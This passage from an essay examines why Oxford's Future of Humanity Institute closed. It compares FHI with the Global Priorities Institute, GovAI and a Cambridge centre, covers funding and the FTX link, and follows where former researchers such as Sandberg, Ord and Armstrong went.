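The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is the closest comparison. According to its *History of GPI*, it studied questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, including longtermism, existential risk and digital minds. In the LessWrong thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a commenter called GPI the closest thing to FHI still at Oxford and thought many of its papers could have come from either institute.

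But GPI worked more conventionally. It held 20 academic workshops, published in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, and trained young economists who went on to universities such as Berkeley and MIT. Ough described it as "less zany than FHI and more academically legible", meaning that other academics could more easily recognise and judge its work. GPI also changed directors, which FHI never did. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, the economist Eva Vivalt announced that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to succeed the founding director, Hilary Greaves.

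GPI closed in 2025. In 2024, its survival had seemed to show that an institute with FHI's interests could last in the Faculty if it behaved more like its neighbours. Ough made the same comparison in his 2025 book, which has a production date of 21 June, about six weeks before GPI closed.

The notice on GPI's website gives no reason, and neither Oxford nor GPI's former staff appear to have published one. The Faculty may have found GPI too much to manage as well. GPI's researchers may have preferred to work elsewhere, since MacAskill was also working for Forethought, a non-profit outside the university. Or GPI may have run out of money.

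GPI and FHI shared a major funder, Open Philanthropy. According to *Global Priorities Institute*, an entry in the EA Forum's topic guide, GPI started with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors. Open Philanthropy later recommended £2,065,000 for GPI's running costs through Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity outside the university. It made two further grants, totalling £2,395,000, through the charity and Oxford. Someone from the institute acknowledged on the EA Forum that money had become harder to get, but said that Open Philanthropy was not GPI's only funder. Keeping some of its money outside Oxford may have spared GPI the sort of delay that involved 308 emails at FHI, though the grant notices don't explain the arrangement.

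GPI's closure weakens the argument that FHI could have survived by becoming more conventional. GPI published the kind of work that philosophers and economists respect, but it lasted less than half as long as FHI. An institute can do conventional research and still have poor relations with administrators, though, and there is no public account of how GPI got on with the Faculty's office. The case therefore does little to test Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that cooperation would have helped FHI.

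GPI's closure also makes it less useful as evidence that the FTX collapse didn't decide FHI's fate. GPI had closer ties to Bankman-Fried than FHI did, yet it stayed open for more than two and a half years after FTX failed, and for 15 months after FHI closed, so any effect of the scandal on it must have been slow. But without knowing why GPI closed, nobody can say that the Faculty kept it in spite of FTX.

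There is also too little evidence to conclude that the Faculty caused both institutes to close. FHI complained about the Faculty in its farewell statement, but GPI's notice contains no complaint. Staff who hoped to keep working in universities might have had reason to be tactful, but their silence isn't evidence of a quarrel.

The Cambridge centre's survival is weaker evidence for cooperation than it looks, because the centre was only 12 years old when FHI closed. At the same age, in 2017, FHI was launching its AI governance programme and about to receive its largest grant, and it too could have seemed like proof that an unconventional institute can thrive in a university. The freeze came when FHI was about 15, an age the Cambridge centre won't reach until 2027. Cooperation doesn't seem to have been easy at Cambridge either, since Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that he had spent years "banging my head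 against various walls" while trying to do similar things with less power than Bostrom had.

GovAI is the best argument for leaving. Sandberg writes that it has had great success since becoming independent, and Ough described it in 2025 as helping to shape how society manages AI. Unlike FHI in 2005, however, GovAI already had a team and a reputation, both built at Oxford, when it left, and governments and companies were increasingly interested in its subject. This suggests starting in a university and leaving once the group can operate independently. FHI could probably have left by 2018, when it had a bestselling book and a generous donor.

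Oxford may also have considered such alternatives. One commenter on the closure recalled being consulted, before the email scandal, for a review of FHI's position in the university and its "various options". The review's results don't appear to be public.

Comparing these four organisations can't settle whether an institute like FHI can last in a university. FHI and GPI shared a Faculty and a major donor, and GovAI was once part of FHI, so they are hardly independent. The comparison also leaves out groups that failed early or never found a university to host them, because few people have heard of such groups.

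### Where the researchers went

By 2025 most of FHI's senior researchers were doing similar work, usually outside universities. Ough reports that Armstrong had co-founded a start-up trying to develop fundamentally safe AI and Drexler was still working on AI governance and strategy. Sandberg had joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, a new independent institute in Stockholm that seemed likely to give him as much freedom as FHI had. He was about to publish *Grand Futures*, a reputedly gigantic book on the physical limits of what advanced civilisations could achieve.

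Ord and Moorhouse had joined MacAskill at Forethought, which studies the transition to AI systems far more capable than people. Forethought is based in Oxford but not affiliated with the university, and it comes closest to reuniting FHI and GPI. Ough had reported in his 2024 article that Ord was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. At least one of FHI's leading researchers had therefore found a place elsewhere in the university, so Oxford could evidently still house some of this work without the institute.

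Most former staff who discuss FHI in Ough's 2025 book speak warmly of it. Moorhouse called it "a crazy and interesting thing to be part of", and Hammond said his main feeling was gratitude. Sandberg argued that the world needs more places like it because today's culture is too pessimistic and too afraid of risk. He compared the value of such groups to that of Xerox PARC, the Californian laboratory where much of modern personal computing began, and the cafés of 1920s Vienna. He added that he wasn't claiming FHI had come anywhere near that level.

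Cremer wouldn't want a successor to copy FHI's approach. She told Ough that some of its research may have harmed the understanding of global risk, and that people shouldn't divide existential risk into separate categories such as AI and pandemics. She would instead study the institutions and pressures that produce the danger. Ough gives the example of factory farming, which makes pandemics more likely because a few companies collect the profits while everyone shares the risk. According to Ough, FHI usually replied that such work was worthwhile but unlikely to bring quick results, especially from a small institute. This is a reasonable defence of how FHI divided its own time, but a new institute that could wait longer for results could still take up Cremer's subject.

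### Had FHI run its course?

Sandberg thinks FHI could have achieved far more, but he takes some comfort that it "did not live past its time". Organisations can lose their purpose, he writes, and keep using resources that others could use better. In his blog post about the closure, he compares organisations and movements to species that succeed one another in an ecosystem. The transhumanism of the 1990s gave rise to rationalism, which gave rise to effective altruism, and each new movement attracted people who would once have joined an older one. A friend suggested to him that every organisation should close after 20 years and restart only if it is still useful.

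A time limit would have let FHI's staff and donors plan for the end. But the suggestion depends on someone being able to restart an organisation that deserves to continue, and under the freeze FHI couldn't even replace the people who left. In the same post, Sandberg writes that FHI closed too early, and concedes that good forces alone don't drive this kind of succession.

Ord was also consoling at the farewell in the pub, where he said FHI had far outlasted its first three years of funding and its offspring were "alive and well". He concluded that perhaps nothing would replace it, but perhaps that was okay. He also called its death "overdetermined". If he was right, following any single piece of advice would probably not have saved FHI. Better relations with administrators, for example, would not have changed the hiring rules, and FHI would still have had the same director if it had moved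 to the physics faculty.

Bostrom sounds more relieved than sad. In 2024 he told Ough that he was "now a free man" and had had his "fill of academia". He thought FHI had lived up to the spirit of what Martin had in mind. He said it was too early to tell whether it had been good for the world, but he was confident it had helped people think about humanity's future.

His wish that he had ended FHI in 2019 or 2020 is easier to understand in hindsight than it would have been at the time. FHI was then around its largest, although relations with the Faculty were already getting worse and, by his account, new rules were slowing the institute down. Closing it then would have spared people years of decline. But the COVID-19 forecasts, *Future Proof* and FHI's programme on digital minds might never have happened, unless the researchers had found a way to continue together elsewhere. GovAI did so in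 2021, but it was a single team with one subject, while FHI's researchers worked on subjects ranging from pandemics to the far future of the universe.
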